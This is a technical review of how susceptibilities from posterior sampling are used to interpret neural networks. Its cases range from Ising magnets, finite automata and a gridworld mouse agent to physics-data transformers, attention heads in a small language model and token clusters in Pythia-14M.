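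The test used 20,000 samples at each of a range of temperatures. Up to an inverse temperature of about β = 0.2, the spins are nearly independent and the covariances with the left and right halves are both small. Between 0.3 and 0.4, the covariance with the left half grows quickly while the other stays small, and near 0.35 it is more than 25 times as large. The ratio then falls towards 1 near the critical value of 0.44, and the measurement no longer shows which side the probe is on.

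The contrast depends on how far a spin's influence reaches. The exact solution of the Ising model on an infinite grid without walls gives a correlation length of about 2.6 sites at β = 0.35 and more than 300 at β = 0.44. At 0.35, a spin therefore affects only nearby spins, and a wall makes a large difference. At 0.44, its influence extends across all 20 columns, both through the gap and around the outside, because the grid wraps around and its first and last columns are neighbours along their whole length. The ratio would therefore be lower for a probe close to that edge.

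Above 0.44 both estimates collapse because the simulation gets stuck in one arrangement of spins, the sampling problem described earlier.

In a second experiment, Elliott and Murfet removed the spins along all four edges, so the grid no longer wrapped around. A horizontal wall without a gap divides the right half into a top region, B, and a bottom region, C. Both are open to the left half, A. Elliott and Murfet placed two probes in each region and measured the covariance of each probe with each region's total spin at β = 0.44.

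| Probe | Region A (left) | Region B (top right) | Region C (bottom right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper part of A | 25–41 | about 15 | about 3 |
| Lower part of A | 25–41 | about 4 | about 13 |
| Two probes in B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| Two probes in C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

Every probe responds most strongly to its own region. The near-zero entries show that B and C are separated, and the intermediate entries show that A connects to both. The two probes in A differ because each is closer to a different region on the right.

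This structure is visible at the same temperature at which the wall in the first experiment was not, probably because the second wall has no gap and no route around the outside. So the method can miss structure near a phase transition, depending on the layout. If all of a network's heads respond alike to a probe, the network may have no relevant divisions, or t may be at a value where everything varies together. Repeating the estimates at several values of t would help distinguish these explanations.

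The matrix also did not reveal the regions themselves, because Elliott and Murfet defined its three columns from the known layout. The measurement only assigned probes to those regions and showed how the regions connect. If the two researchers had recorded the total spin of the right half, the columns for B and C would have merged into one, probes in B and C would have had nearly the same entries, and the wall would have disappeared from the matrix.

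### Programs that solve the same task

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) applies susceptibilities to programs. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. It has a finite set of states and a table of rules, each giving its next action for one combination of state and symbol. Most of the experiments use finite automata, which are Turing machines that read each symbol once and never write, so each rule gives only the next state.

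A rule table is discrete, so it has no loss surface. Snikkers and colleagues therefore replace each entry with a probability distribution over possible entries, as if the computer that runs the program sometimes misread its rules. These probabilities are the weights, and an exact program is a point where every distribution puts all its probability on one entry. The loss depends on the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over inputs. A component is a single rule, and a data perturbation makes one input string count more.

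The task is to accept a string if it contains an A or a 0. Each string consists either of As and Bs or of 0s and 1s. The automata have a start state, an accept state, a reject state and two intermediate states, s₁ and s₂. The response matrix has 28 rows, one for each test string of one to three symbols, and 15 columns, one for each rule that can vary.

The first theorem concerns automata that keep their decisions apart. Suppose that accepted strings only ever pass through s₁ and rejected strings only through s₂. A rule for s₂ then has no effect on an accepted string x, so varying that rule alone leaves the error on x at zero. Every term in the covariance that multiplies the rule's loss by the error on x therefore vanishes, and the susceptibility reduces to

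χ = a_C b_x + c_C

Here a_C is the average of the component observable for rule C, b_x is the average squared error on x when all rules vary, and c_C does not depend on x. Every column in this block of the matrix is a linear combination of two columns, one containing the values b_x and one containing only ones, so the block has rank at most 2.

The entries in this block are generally not zero, although the program never uses the rule on those strings. Like the extra term in an attention head's susceptibility, they come from the change in how much probability the posterior gives to the rest of the weights. A nonzero susceptibility therefore does not by itself show that a component takes part in processing an input.

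The second theorem is about symmetry. Exchanging A with 0 and B with 1 leaves the task unchanged, and some automata also keep the same rule table under this exchange, either alone or combined with swapping s₁ and s₂. The theorem shows that if the input distribution, the prior and the simulated computer also treat the exchanged symbols alike, the response matrix of such an automaton stays the same when one exchanges the corresponding rows and columns. The proof is a change of variables that leaves the posterior unchanged.

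Snikkers and colleagues estimated the matrices of five example automata by sampling. For each exchange, they calculated a symmetry defect, which is 0 for a perfectly symmetric matrix and can be at most 1. The defect was between 0.005 and 0.040 for automata with the symmetry and between 0.19 and 0.30 for those without it.

The ranks also agreed with the theory, at 1 and 2 for an automaton that separates its paths and 4 and 5 for one that mixes them. The low ranks are only weak evidence that the sampling was accurate. The error on x is exactly zero in every draw where only an irrelevant rule varies, so the estimates have the form a_C b_x + c_C even if the sampler is badly wrong. The symmetry test is a stronger check because noisy estimates would break the symmetry, but it could still miss a bias that affected both alphabets equally.

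They then examined all the solutions. Fifteen rules with five possible next states each give about 30.5 billion automata, of which 18,980,499 classify all the test strings correctly. Many of these differ only in rules that no test string uses. Keeping one automaton from each such group leaves 38,019, each described by the 420 numbers in its matrix.

The automata that separate their paths form one large cluster on a two-dimensional map of these matrices. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, shows the symmetries as reflections. Exchanging the two alphabets in an automaton's rules moves the automaton to its mirror image along one of the leading components, and automata that the exchange leaves unchanged lie on the axis of reflection. The first component orders the automata largely by how much their accepting and rejecting paths overlap and how soon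 they reach a decision.

The converse of the rank theorem also held in this set. Whenever some division of the states gave two blocks of rank at most 2, the automaton separated its paths. This converse has been observed but not proved. It is more useful for interpretability than the theorem itself because it allows the program's structure to be inferred from measurements. Most of these runs used a simulated computer that violates the symmetry theorem's assumption, but the predicted symmetries still appeared. Repeating the main analyses with a computer that satisfies the assumption gave almost the same results.

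Running an automaton on the 28 strings and noting which states it visits also shows whether it separates its paths. Snikkers and colleagues coloured their maps with properties computed this way, so they knew what to look for. The result shows that the response matrix contains this information, but not that a researcher who lacked it would have recognised what the clusters meant.

### Agents in a gridworld

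*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn by trial and error. A simulated mouse moves around an 11 × 11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, with a larger reward for a shorter route. The paper replaces the loss with the regret G(w), which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward earned with weights w. The posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−tG(w)), and the covariance identity still holds.

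Each data perturbation gives more weight to one of the 14,520 starting positions, which are the possible placements of the mouse and cheese. The components are six parts of a network with about 197,000 weights: three convolutional blocks that process the grid as an image, two feedforward layers and an output layer. The grid is small enough to calculate the regret of any network exactly, so all the noise comes from sampling the weights.

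In the main experiments, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40% of the training episodes and in a random place in the rest. Training then usually went through three phases:

- In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is.
- In phase 2, it heads for the top-left corner and picks up the cheese if it lies on a shortest path.
- In phase 3, it goes straight to the cheese.

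In phase 1, the policy still ignores the cheese, but the susceptibilities already differ between starting positions from which the mouse could reach it and those from which it couldn't. Elliott and colleagues see this as a sign that the network has begun to represent the layout of the grid. Much of the difference may follow from the reward, though. If the mouse almost never reaches the cheese from some position, small weight changes barely affect the regret there, and the covariance will be close to zero whatever the network represents.

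A few positions with almost no chance of reward were exceptions. In these, the mouse starts on the top row with the cheese just below the corner, or in the left column with the cheese just to the right of the corner. The mouse ends up in the corner, one step from the cheese, which probably explains why a small change in the weights matters there. Elliott and colleagues predicted that these positions help the network reach phase 3, and tested this by training new networks without them. As a control, they removed the matching positions at the opposite corner.

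| Starting positions removed | Runs | In phase 3 by checkpoint 5,000 | In phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 35% | 91% |
| Matching positions at the opposite corner | 100 | 37% | 89% |
| Positions with unusual susceptibilities | 100 | 18% | 67% |

This is a successful prediction about training, checked against a suitable control. It is weaker evidence about the network's internal structure, because positions one step short of a reward are probably useful to any learner.

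At the start of phase 3, the susceptibilities form two groups, although the mouse now reaches the cheese from everywhere. One group contains positions to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, which the phase 2 policy already handled well. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network uses a simpler procedure for these positions than for the rest. This interpretation assumes that lower susceptibility means lower complexity, which is not always true, as in the one-weight examples above. The groups merge during phase 3. The spread of the susceptibilities shrinks about sevenfold on average and the local learning coefficient falls, while the policy hardly changes.

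A similar asymmetry appeared even when the training data was unbiased, with the cheese equally likely to be anywhere. At an early checkpoint, one or two of the four main directions stood out in 79% of 101 runs, such as the mouse being directly to the left of the cheese. The direction varied between runs and depended mainly on the random starting weights.

Elliott and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a layer's output while the network runs, to check that these groups reflect a difference in how the network computes its moves. They recorded a layer's output for one position and again with the cheese reflected to the opposite side of the mouse. They then added a multiple of the difference to the original output and found the smallest multiple that stopped the network from moving the mouse towards the cheese. They expected this multiple to be larger for the directions that the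 susceptibilities singled out, because a specialised procedure should be harder to disrupt.

In the second feedforward layer, the threshold was higher for those directions in 76% of the 79 runs they could test, by 0.076 on average (95% interval 0.054 to 0.098). The third convolutional block and the first feedforward layer gave similar results. The second convolutional block showed no clear difference, and the first showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. In another test, they placed the mouse directly to the right of the cheese in 30% of the training episodes. That direction became the only one singled out in 77 of 100 runs, compared with about 15% under uniform training.

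Susceptibilities and steering did not always agree. In one set of runs where half the episodes had the cheese in the corner, positions to the right of the cheese and below it were harder to steer even when the susceptibilities did not distinguish them. By the end of uniform training, only 2 of 97 runs still had a distinguished direction, but the directions distinguished earlier were still harder to steer. Runs that skipped phase 2 also had a larger steering asymmetry than runs that went through it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the simpler procedure were left over from phase 2.

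Elliott and colleagues conclude that the susceptibilities capture only part of the asymmetry. No independent description of the network's procedure exists to settle which measurement is right. Elliott and colleagues also compared the susceptibilities with the average regret for each direction under the posterior, and found correlations of 0.77 and 0.87 early in phase 3. This is weaker support than steering, because both quantities come from the same kind of posterior sampling.

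The researchers also informally tried the reverse problem, choosing starting positions to produce a desired internal change, but the results were not clear enough to pursue. Other researchers have tested this on a parenthesis-balancing task.

### Networks trained on physical data

Hitchcock and colleagues perturb a physical parameter of the system that generates the data. Their first system is percolation on a 16 × 16 grid. Each site is occupied with probability h, and the data contain only grids in which a connected cluster of occupied sites runs from the bottom row to the top. A transformer with about 15 million weights predicts the sites one at a time, starting from the bottom, and receives h as part of its input. The training data mix values of h from 0.35 to 0.6.

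Raising h makes grids with many occupied sites more common. If K(x) is the number of occupied sites in grid x, the logarithm of the grid's probability changes at the rate (K(x) − average K)/(h(1 − h)). Multiplying by the loss and averaging over grids gives the derivative of the expected loss, and the covariance identity then gives

χ(h) = −Cov_w[A(w), Cov_x[K(x), ℓ(x, w)]] / (h(1 − h))

The inner covariance is over grids and the outer one is over weights. The observable A is the loss on grids generated with the same h. Hitchcock and colleagues measured the response over the whole range of h, not only at one training distribution.

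They also calculated a version of the susceptibility that counts only the prediction losses at critical sites. A site is critical if it must be occupied for a path to the top to remain possible, given the sites the network has already seen. Non-critical sites are the majority and dominate the ordinary loss, so the full susceptibility can hide how well the network has learned the physical rule.

The full susceptibility was negative for h below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. It shrank towards zero during training. Hitchcock and colleagues interpreted this as the network becoming calibrated across the mixture, which has little to do with percolation. The critical-site version, by contrast, was positive everywhere and larger at small h. They took this to mean that grids with low h are better for learning percolation, and tested this by retraining with different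 mixtures.

Networks trained mostly on low values of h learned faster, and those trained mostly on high values learned more slowly, as measured by the height of the tallest cluster after the network filled in the top half of a grid. This makes physical sense because a spanning cluster in a sparse grid has few alternative routes, so the choice at a critical site matters more. Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient predicted the ordering. The dot product of the gradients of the loss at each h and at critical sites gave a similar ordering, although it changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation. This simpler quantity might therefore have led to the same choice of data.

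The susceptibilities tracked how hard the rule was to learn, but showed nothing unusual near h = 0.593, where an infinite grid has its phase transition. Hitchcock and colleagues attribute this to the small grid and note that they did not design the experiment to look for the transition. The selection of grids may also matter, because the transition is the point where spanning clusters become common, and every grid in the data already has one.

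The second system has 64 particles that fall in a box and collide like damped springs. A transformer with about 433,000 weights predicts their state a short time later. The data distribution has no natural parameter, so Hitchcock and colleagues introduced one, h, by multiplying the probability of each state by exp(hψ), where ψ is the total collision force, and normalising. Setting h = 0 gives the original distribution. The observable is the loss when only the attention heads vary.

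The susceptibility was positive early in training, which they interpret to mean that the heads were poorly suited to states with many collisions. It turned negative at about the same time as the network's error on colliding particles dropped sharply. When all the weights varied, the susceptibility stayed flat. The choice of component was therefore essential. Here the physics suggested the attention heads, because only attention passes information between particles in this architecture, so the heads had to be involved in collisions. The change of sign agrees with what was already known, and the error on colliding particles shows the same development directly.

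Hitchcock and colleagues chose the sampler settings by checking that the sampled losses rose from their starting value and then levelled off, without looking at the susceptibilities. They did not study how much the results depend on those settings, and Elliott and colleagues did not test this for the groups in the gridworld.

### What carries over to language models

These studies suggest that susceptibilities are more than noise or a restatement of the loss. In networks with up to 15 million weights, susceptibilities reflected real divisions and symmetries, and two predictions based on them held up when researchers retrained the networks.

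These systems were much easier to study than a language model. A trained language model is usually not at a true minimum of its loss, as an exact program is. Snikkers and colleagues could compute the loss on all 28 inputs, and Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret over all 14,520 starting positions, whereas a researcher studying a language model can only sample text. The systems also had natural components, because each region of the magnet and each rule of an automaton had a definite place in the layout. Attention heads are convenient units, but a network may spread one computation over several heads or use one head for several computations. The merged regions in the magnet show how a poor choice of components can hide a real boundary.

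The method's failures on small systems are more likely than its successes to carry over to larger networks, because greater size does not remove their causes. A missing pattern in a language model's response matrix is therefore not proof that a structure is absent, nor is a single large entry proof that a head handles a token.

Success in tests on a magnet does not show that a clear pattern in a language model corresponds to a mechanism, so that pattern needs its own evidence. In language models, the closest equivalent of a known answer is a circuit that researchers have identified by other means, such as the induction circuit in the two-layer model of Baker and colleagues.

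## Attention heads in a small language model, and their development

Earlier work had assigned roles to the attention heads in the two-layer transformer that Baker and colleagues studied, which makes it possible to test whether susceptibilities group the heads correctly. The version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists a fifth author, Vinayak Pathak.

### The experiment

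The researchers drew 20,000 tokens at random, each with its context, from each of the thirteen subsets of the Pile. They estimated the susceptibility of all sixteen heads to each token at the end of training. This gives a response matrix for each layer with 260,000 rows, one per token, and eight columns, one per head. They standardised each column, which includes subtracting its mean.

Baker and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to each layer. Each component is a weighted combination of heads, and a head's weight is called its loading. The components are ordered by the variance they explain. A token's score on a component is the sum over heads of loading times standardised susceptibility. Because of the factorisation into modes, they expect principal components to reflect mixtures of patterns in the data.

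To interpret the scores, they defined six patterns:

- A word start is a space followed by letters, such as " The".
- A word end is a group of letters that completes a word, such as "ength" in "wa vel ength".
- A word part is a group of letters that does not complete its word, such as "vel".
- An induction pattern is the second token of a repeated, otherwise uncommon pair.
- A spacing token consists of spaces, tabs or line breaks.
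- A right delimiter is a closing bracket, alone or with punctuation.

They then calculated how many of the tokens with the most extreme scores followed each pattern.

### Reading the sign as expression or suppression

The per-token susceptibility has a part that depends on the token and a part that is constant across tokens. Subtracting the head's mean removes the constant part. The remaining part depends on how the loss on the token varies with the training loss as the weights move. Baker and colleagues interpret its sign as follows.

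If the value is negative, changes to the head's weights that make the token less probable also tend to raise the training loss. Damaging the head therefore damages this prediction too, as expected if the head helps to make it. In this case, the head is said to express the continuation.

If the value is positive, changes that make the token more probable tend to raise the training loss. The trained head then seems to hold the token's probability down, perhaps by promoting a different token, and is said to suppress the continuation.

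Head 0:0's susceptibility to the token "to" depends on context. In scientific papers from arXiv, its susceptibilities to this token form two clusters, with positive values for the ordinary English word and negative values for the "to" in "\to", a command in the typesetting language LaTeX, as in "N \to \infty".

In the LaTeX case, the context x ends with the backslash and y is "to". Each draw of the sampler changes the weights of head 0:0 and gives two values, the excess training loss and the gap between the loss on this "to" and the training loss. Suppose four draws give excess losses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and gaps of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Their covariance is 0.00125. If the gap also averages 1.15 when all the weights vary, the susceptibility is −0.00125, so the head expresses "to" after the backslash.

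The result depends on that last average. If the gap averages 1.25 when all the weights vary, the estimator adds 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.0025, and the susceptibility becomes +0.00125. The head now counts as suppressing the token, although its own draws are unchanged.

Standardisation does not remove this contribution, because it differs between tokens. It is positive for tokens whose loss rises more than average when the rest of the network moves too. It can also be much larger than the head's own covariance. Suppose the loss is a bowl with equal curvature in every direction, and the loss on one token is more sharply curved than average by the same proportion everywhere. The head's covariance then lowers the susceptibility, and the contribution from the rest of the network raises it by N/2 times as much, where N is the number of directions outside the head.

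The published values suggest that this matters in the real model. On GitHub code, head 0:0 has an average susceptibility to a space of −1.49 before standardisation. An ordinary covariance could reach that size only if the product of the standard deviations of the excess loss and the gap were at least 1.49, which seems large when only one head moves.

Some of the most positive values also belong to highly predictable tokens, such as "ength" after "wa vel", "nces" after "differe" and "://" after "http". Baker and colleagues interpret these values as the heads opposing these continuations. Alternatively, the loss on an almost certain token may have more room to rise when noise disturbs the whole network. They do not report the two contributions separately, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations.

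The sign of a susceptibility is relative to the average token, so a positive sign need not mean opposition even without this complication. In the linear regression described earlier, the weight cannot affect the prediction for an example with x = 0, yet the susceptibility to that example is positive.

Baker and colleagues also compared the signs of their susceptibilities with an existing notion of suppression. Other researchers identify prediction and suppression neurons from the weights alone, using each output neuron's direct effect on the score of each vocabulary token. If a negative susceptibility meant that a head directly promotes a token, tokens with negative average susceptibilities should tend to receive positive direct effects. Baker and colleagues found no such relation. The fits explained very little of the variance, and the slopes had inconsistent signs.

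The test averaged over all neurons in a head and all contexts of a token, so it could have missed a more specific link. Averaging over contexts would merge the two clusters for "to", for example. Still, the test found no independent support in the weights for the expression and suppression interpretation.

### What the principal components separate

| Principal component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Tokens with positive scores | Tokens with negative scores |
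|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word ends, induction patterns, right delimiters | Word starts, spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word ends | Induction patterns |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Vary between layers | Right delimiters |

The first principal component has nearly equal loadings on all heads. Baker and colleagues call it word segmentation, because its scores separate the starts of words from their ends. They compare this to how human infants must learn to find word boundaries in a stream of speech.

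A simpler possible explanation for the equal loadings is that the estimator uses the same all-weights average for every head. The pattern in the tokens also fits this explanation, since the end of a word is often easy to predict from its beginning, while the next word is much harder to predict. The first principal component may therefore track how sensitive a prediction is to the network as a whole, rather than specifically whether the network has learned word boundaries.

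The second principal component is more informative about individual heads. In each layer, it has positive loadings on the heads of the induction circuit (0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0, 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1) and negative loadings on all the others. Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit expresses induction patterns and the other heads suppress them, and that these roles are reversed for word ends.

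The signs of individual heads' susceptibilities do not fully support this description. On patent text, the susceptibilities of heads 1:0 to 1:5 shift towards positive values for induction patterns, but those of 1:6 do too, though less. If positive values are read as suppression, then 1:6, an induction head, suppresses the patterns it helps to predict. Differences between heads are easier to interpret, because subtracting one head's susceptibilities from another's largely cancels the response they share. In these differences, induction patterns stand out as tokens whose loss is relatively sensitive to the weights of the induction circuit.

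The same grouping appeared in three more models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. The heads differ between models. For example, the induction head is 1:0 in the second model, while the fourth has induction heads 1:1 and 1:3. In each model, the circuit's heads were the ones with positive loadings.

This agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. The first principal component is nearly uniform, so the second must have loadings of both signs, which split the eight heads into two groups. There are 127 possible splits, and if all were equally likely, the correct one would appear in a given layer less than 1% of the time.

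The third principal component partly corresponds to bracket matching. Right delimiters have negative scores, and earlier work had linked three of the five heads with positive loadings (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) to closing brackets. The role of a fourth, 1:4, is less clear. It seems to specialise in phrases such as verbs with particles, and in the slashes of web addresses, which Baker and colleagues suggest one could view as generalised brackets. They acknowledge that this correspondence is weaker than for the induction circuit.

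Per-token values also help explain why heads respond differently to a whole dataset. On GitHub code, head 0:1 responds more negatively than the other heads. Its negative susceptibilities sum to about −205,000 over 163,000 tokens, compared with −145,000 for head 0:0. About 43,000 of these tokens are spaces, and their average susceptibility is −1.89 for head 0:1 and −1.49 for head 0:0. Spaces therefore account for about 17,000 of the 60,000 difference, and the rest comes from other tokens or remains unexplained.

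### Comparison with ablation

Earlier work identified the heads' roles mainly by ablation, which disables part of a network and measures how its predictions change. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) replaced one head's output at a time with its average. They then selected the 1,000 tokens in context whose loss rose most, from 100,000 samples of training text. They automatically assigned each token to the first category that fit: induction pattern, matched bracket, sequence with gaps or contiguous sequence. They also inspected the tokens by hand.

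Bracket matching explained 98% of the selected tokens for head 1:5, but only 43.2% for 1:3 and 23.4% for 0:7. Head 1:5 matches symbols such as parentheses and quotation marks, while 1:3 matches verbal pairs such as "neither … nor". Most other heads outside the induction circuit are multigram heads, which predict common token sequences.

The second principal component in layer 1 therefore recovers the ablation study's division between induction and multigram heads. The third only partly recovers the study's bracket-matching heads, and the analysis does not distinguish the kinds of bracket that each head handles. Ablation also directly measures how changing a head affects a prediction, but it is an imperfect reference because later layers sometimes compensate for a disabled head and hide its effect.

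Baker and colleagues found that per-token susceptibilities have almost no correlation with the loss on the same tokens or with the change in loss after ablating a head, this time by setting its output to zero. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain information that simpler measurements lack, but noise would also produce a low correlation.

The comparison was also narrow, since they plotted ablation results only for heads 0:0 and 1:2, on GitHub code and mathematics problems. Both heads are multigram heads, so the plots do not show whether the two methods agree about the induction heads, whose roles are clearest. The first principal component accounts for most of the variance, so the raw values mainly reflect a response the heads share. Comparing ablation effects with the differences between heads would be a more useful test.

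### How much the principal components establish

The informative directions carry less than 2% of the variance. In layer 1, the scores on the first principal component vary about 16 times as much as those on the second. The remaining differences between heads could still be real, since a large response shared by all heads would produce these proportions. But the small share makes the analysis more vulnerable to sampling errors, because an error that is small compared with the total could be large compared with the informative part.

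Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens from each dataset, and the loadings varied little, which rules out an unlucky choice of tokens. Redrawing tokens does not test the sampler, because it produces no new weight samples. The three other trained models are a better test of the sampler, since each needs its own chains. The induction circuit still appeared in the second principal component for these models.

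The researchers' prior knowledge is a more serious limitation. Principal component analysis received no information about the heads' roles, so its agreement with the known circuit is a real test. But the researchers knew which grouping to look for, and they included induction patterns as a category because earlier work had shown that they matter. Someone without that knowledge would have seen word ends at one extreme and a less obvious mixture at the other. The experiment shows that the circuit can be identified from the response matrix, but it is weaker evidence that the method would have discovered the circuit without prior knowledge.

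Baker and colleagues also ran an analysis that did not sort tokens into hand-picked patterns. They combined the heads' susceptibilities to whole datasets at all 29 checkpoints into one matrix, whose first three principal components accounted for 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance. The second component loaded strongly, with opposite signs, on head 0:1 and on the layer 1 multigram heads, and the third had strong negative loadings on both induction heads. The separation of multigram heads from induction heads therefore does not depend on the six patterns or on the final checkpoint alone. However, the heads of the induction circuit were spread over different components, so this analysis did not group the whole circuit.

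### Mapping the model during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same transformer through training, treating each token's sixteen susceptibilities as its coordinates. They compared this to embryology, where biologists map cells by which genes are active, with tokens in place of cells and susceptibilities in place of gene activity.

They drew the maps with UMAP, a method that finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space and arranges the points in two or three dimensions so that neighbours stay close. Each map contains 260,000 tokens, coloured by pattern. There are eight patterns: the earlier six, with a wider delimiter category, plus numbers and formatting symbols.

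They chose four checkpoints from stages that *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had identified from changes in the local learning coefficient. Most of those stages coincided with interpretable changes in the network's computation and behaviour.

| Step | What the model has begun to learn | The map |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Common pairs of tokens | A thin strand with little separation by pattern |
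| 9,000 | Longer sequences; previous-token heads begin to form | Patterns mostly mixed, with one cluster of spacing tokens apart from the rest |
| 17,500 | Induction heads begin to form | A thicker strand with induction patterns on one side and word ends on the other; the spacing cluster touches one end |
| 49,900 | End of training | Clear bands of patterns; the spacing cluster has joined the body at a second place |

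The shape is thin because, with both layers combined, the first principal component accounts for 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training. The strand therefore mostly shows the response that all heads share, which runs along its length. The researchers call the final shape a "rainbow serpent".

The strand widens as the induction circuit develops. The average susceptibility to induction patterns is slightly negative until about step 2,000, then rises slowly at first and rapidly some time before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the share of the induction tokens' variance along the second principal component grows from 2.3% to 6.4%. Earlier measurements found similar timing, with the connection between previous-token and induction heads strengthening gradually from about step 2,000 and most of the change in the induction heads' attention coming after step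 8,500.

The average susceptibility to induction patterns rises in both layers as the network learns to predict them. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the signs, which would mean that the heads on average suppress these patterns more as learning proceeds. The sensitivity explanation fits better, because changing the weights does more harm to a prediction that depends on a learned circuit.

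Combining the layers also weakens the match with the induction circuit. The second principal component now has mostly positive loadings in layer 0 and negative ones in layer 1, so the signs alone show a division between layers. The previous-token and current-token heads still have the largest loadings in layer 0, and the induction heads have the least negative ones in layer 1. The induction circuit separates cleanly only when each layer is analysed separately.

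### The spacing fin

The more original finding is that a group of spacing tokens separates from the strand. These tokens follow other spacing tokens, as in code indentation. By the end of training they form a flat projection, which Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin". Tokens further out on the fin tend to follow longer runs of spacing tokens, sometimes hundreds long.

The researchers suggest that the model has a structure, possibly spread over many heads, that distinguishes spacing tokens and counts them. They support this by showing that average susceptibilities shift progressively as the number of preceding spacing tokens grows, so the fin corresponds to a real trend in the sixteen measurements.

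The trend could arise even if the model does not count spaces. An attention head mixes information from earlier positions, and spaces make up more of that mixture as a run gets longer. This alone could change the head's susceptibility gradually. Wang and colleagues have no explanation of the mechanism, and they present the fin as a target for further work. In later experiments, researchers reweighted the training data to try to make the fin grow or shrink.

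The fin was also less surprising than the map suggests, because Wang and colleagues had already noted in their 2024 ablations that head 0:4 is especially involved with dates and multiple spaces, and head 0:7 with double spaces. The map also showed that such tokens form a large group whose development can be followed through training.

### Shapes that UMAP might create

UMAP can distort large distances and tends to even out differences in the density of points. Poorly chosen settings can also produce clusters that do not exist in the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend caution about the geometry of the serpent.

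They varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear in every version. At step 9,000, the spacing cluster stayed separate when they raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125. Changing how closely UMAP could pack the points made little difference. They also compared the maps with principal component analysis, which reproduces the length of the strand and the separation of induction patterns.

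The fin does not appear in the first three principal components, which account for 98.39% of the variance, so the directions that set it apart must lie largely in the remaining 1.61%. UMAP can show such small differences because it compares each token mainly with its nearest neighbours, which have almost the same position along the dominant direction. For the same reason, it could reveal the small sampling errors that similar tokens share, which could also create a smooth shape.

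An error of this kind is less likely because the other three models also developed a fin. The order of events was less consistent, since a cluster of spacing tokens also separated from the body early in training in the second model, but not in the third or fourth. The evidence is therefore stronger for the fin's existence than for the account in which it detaches from the body and later rejoins it.

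The researchers call the similarity between the four maps a universal "body plan". All four models have the same architecture, tokeniser and training distribution, and the estimates use the same sampler settings, so the agreement shows only that the result is reproducible under those conditions. The tokeniser is particularly relevant to the fin because its small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens. Wang and colleagues expect that a different tokeniser could lead the model to learn different structures.

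## Clusters of tokens in the Pythia models

UMAP may have created some of the shapes in the maps of the two-layer transformer, and the spacing fin may have depended on that model's vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. Gordon and colleagues studied Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, including tokens that represent up to 24 spaces. They grouped tokens with an algorithm that uses the susceptibilities directly, and used UMAP only for illustrations. They found 510 clusters, one of which contains words such as "However" and "Therefore" at the start of a sentence.

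### From tokens to points

Gordon and colleagues drew 60,000 tokens, each with its context, from each of thirteen subsets of the Pile, for a total of 780,000. For every token they estimated 32 susceptibilities, one for each component of the model, and treated these as the coordinates of a point. They describe the components as attention heads, but Pythia-14M has only 24 heads. The total would be 32 if the six feedforward layers and the two layers that convert tokens to vectors and back are also counted.

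The researchers used SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, the sampler that had done best in the benchmark on known models, and took 55 steps between recorded draws. They set t = 3 and γ = 300. This t is a tenth of the value Baker and colleagues used, so the data constrain the weights even less. For a bowl-shaped loss, the pull towards the trained weights acts like an extra curvature of 100 in every direction.

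The response common to all components was removed, as described earlier, before distances between tokens were measured. The first principal component, which largely reflects this response, explains 71% of the variance, so without this step two tokens could be far apart just because the whole network responds more strongly to one of them.

### How the algorithm forms a cluster

The algorithm adapts a method by Andersen, Chung and Lang for finding well-separated groups in a network of linked points. Its central quantity is conductance, which is the total weight of the links leaving a group of tokens divided by the total weight of all links attached to the group's members. For example, if the links attached to 200 tokens have a total weight of 6,000, and links to tokens outside the group account for 900 of this, the conductance is 0.15. A random group of 200 tokens has almost no internal links,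 so its conductance is close to 1.

1. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours among the 32-dimensional points.
2. Give each link the weight exp(−d²/(σ₁σ₂)), where d is the distance between the two tokens and each σ is a token's distance to its own 45th neighbour. If both σ are equal, a neighbour at half that distance gets a weight of 0.78, and the 45th gets 0.37. This scaling makes crowded and sparse regions comparable.
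3. Choose a random token as the seed and rank other tokens by personalised PageRank. This is the share of time that a random walk along the links spends at each token, if the walk jumps back to the seed with probability 0.001 at each step. The calculation is approximate and gives a non-zero rank to about 10,000 tokens.
4. Sort these tokens by rank. Calculate the conductance of the first token, the first two, the first three and so on, and keep the set with the lowest value.
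5. If the set has fewer than 20 tokens, discard the seed as an isolated point. If it contains more than 99% of the ranked tokens, discard all of them, because the seed lay in the dense main body. Otherwise, accept the set as a cluster and remove its members from the pool of possible seeds.
6. Repeat from step 3 until less than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

Early seeds usually fall in the main body. Once the algorithm has discarded most of the main body, later seeds fall in the smaller groups around its edge.

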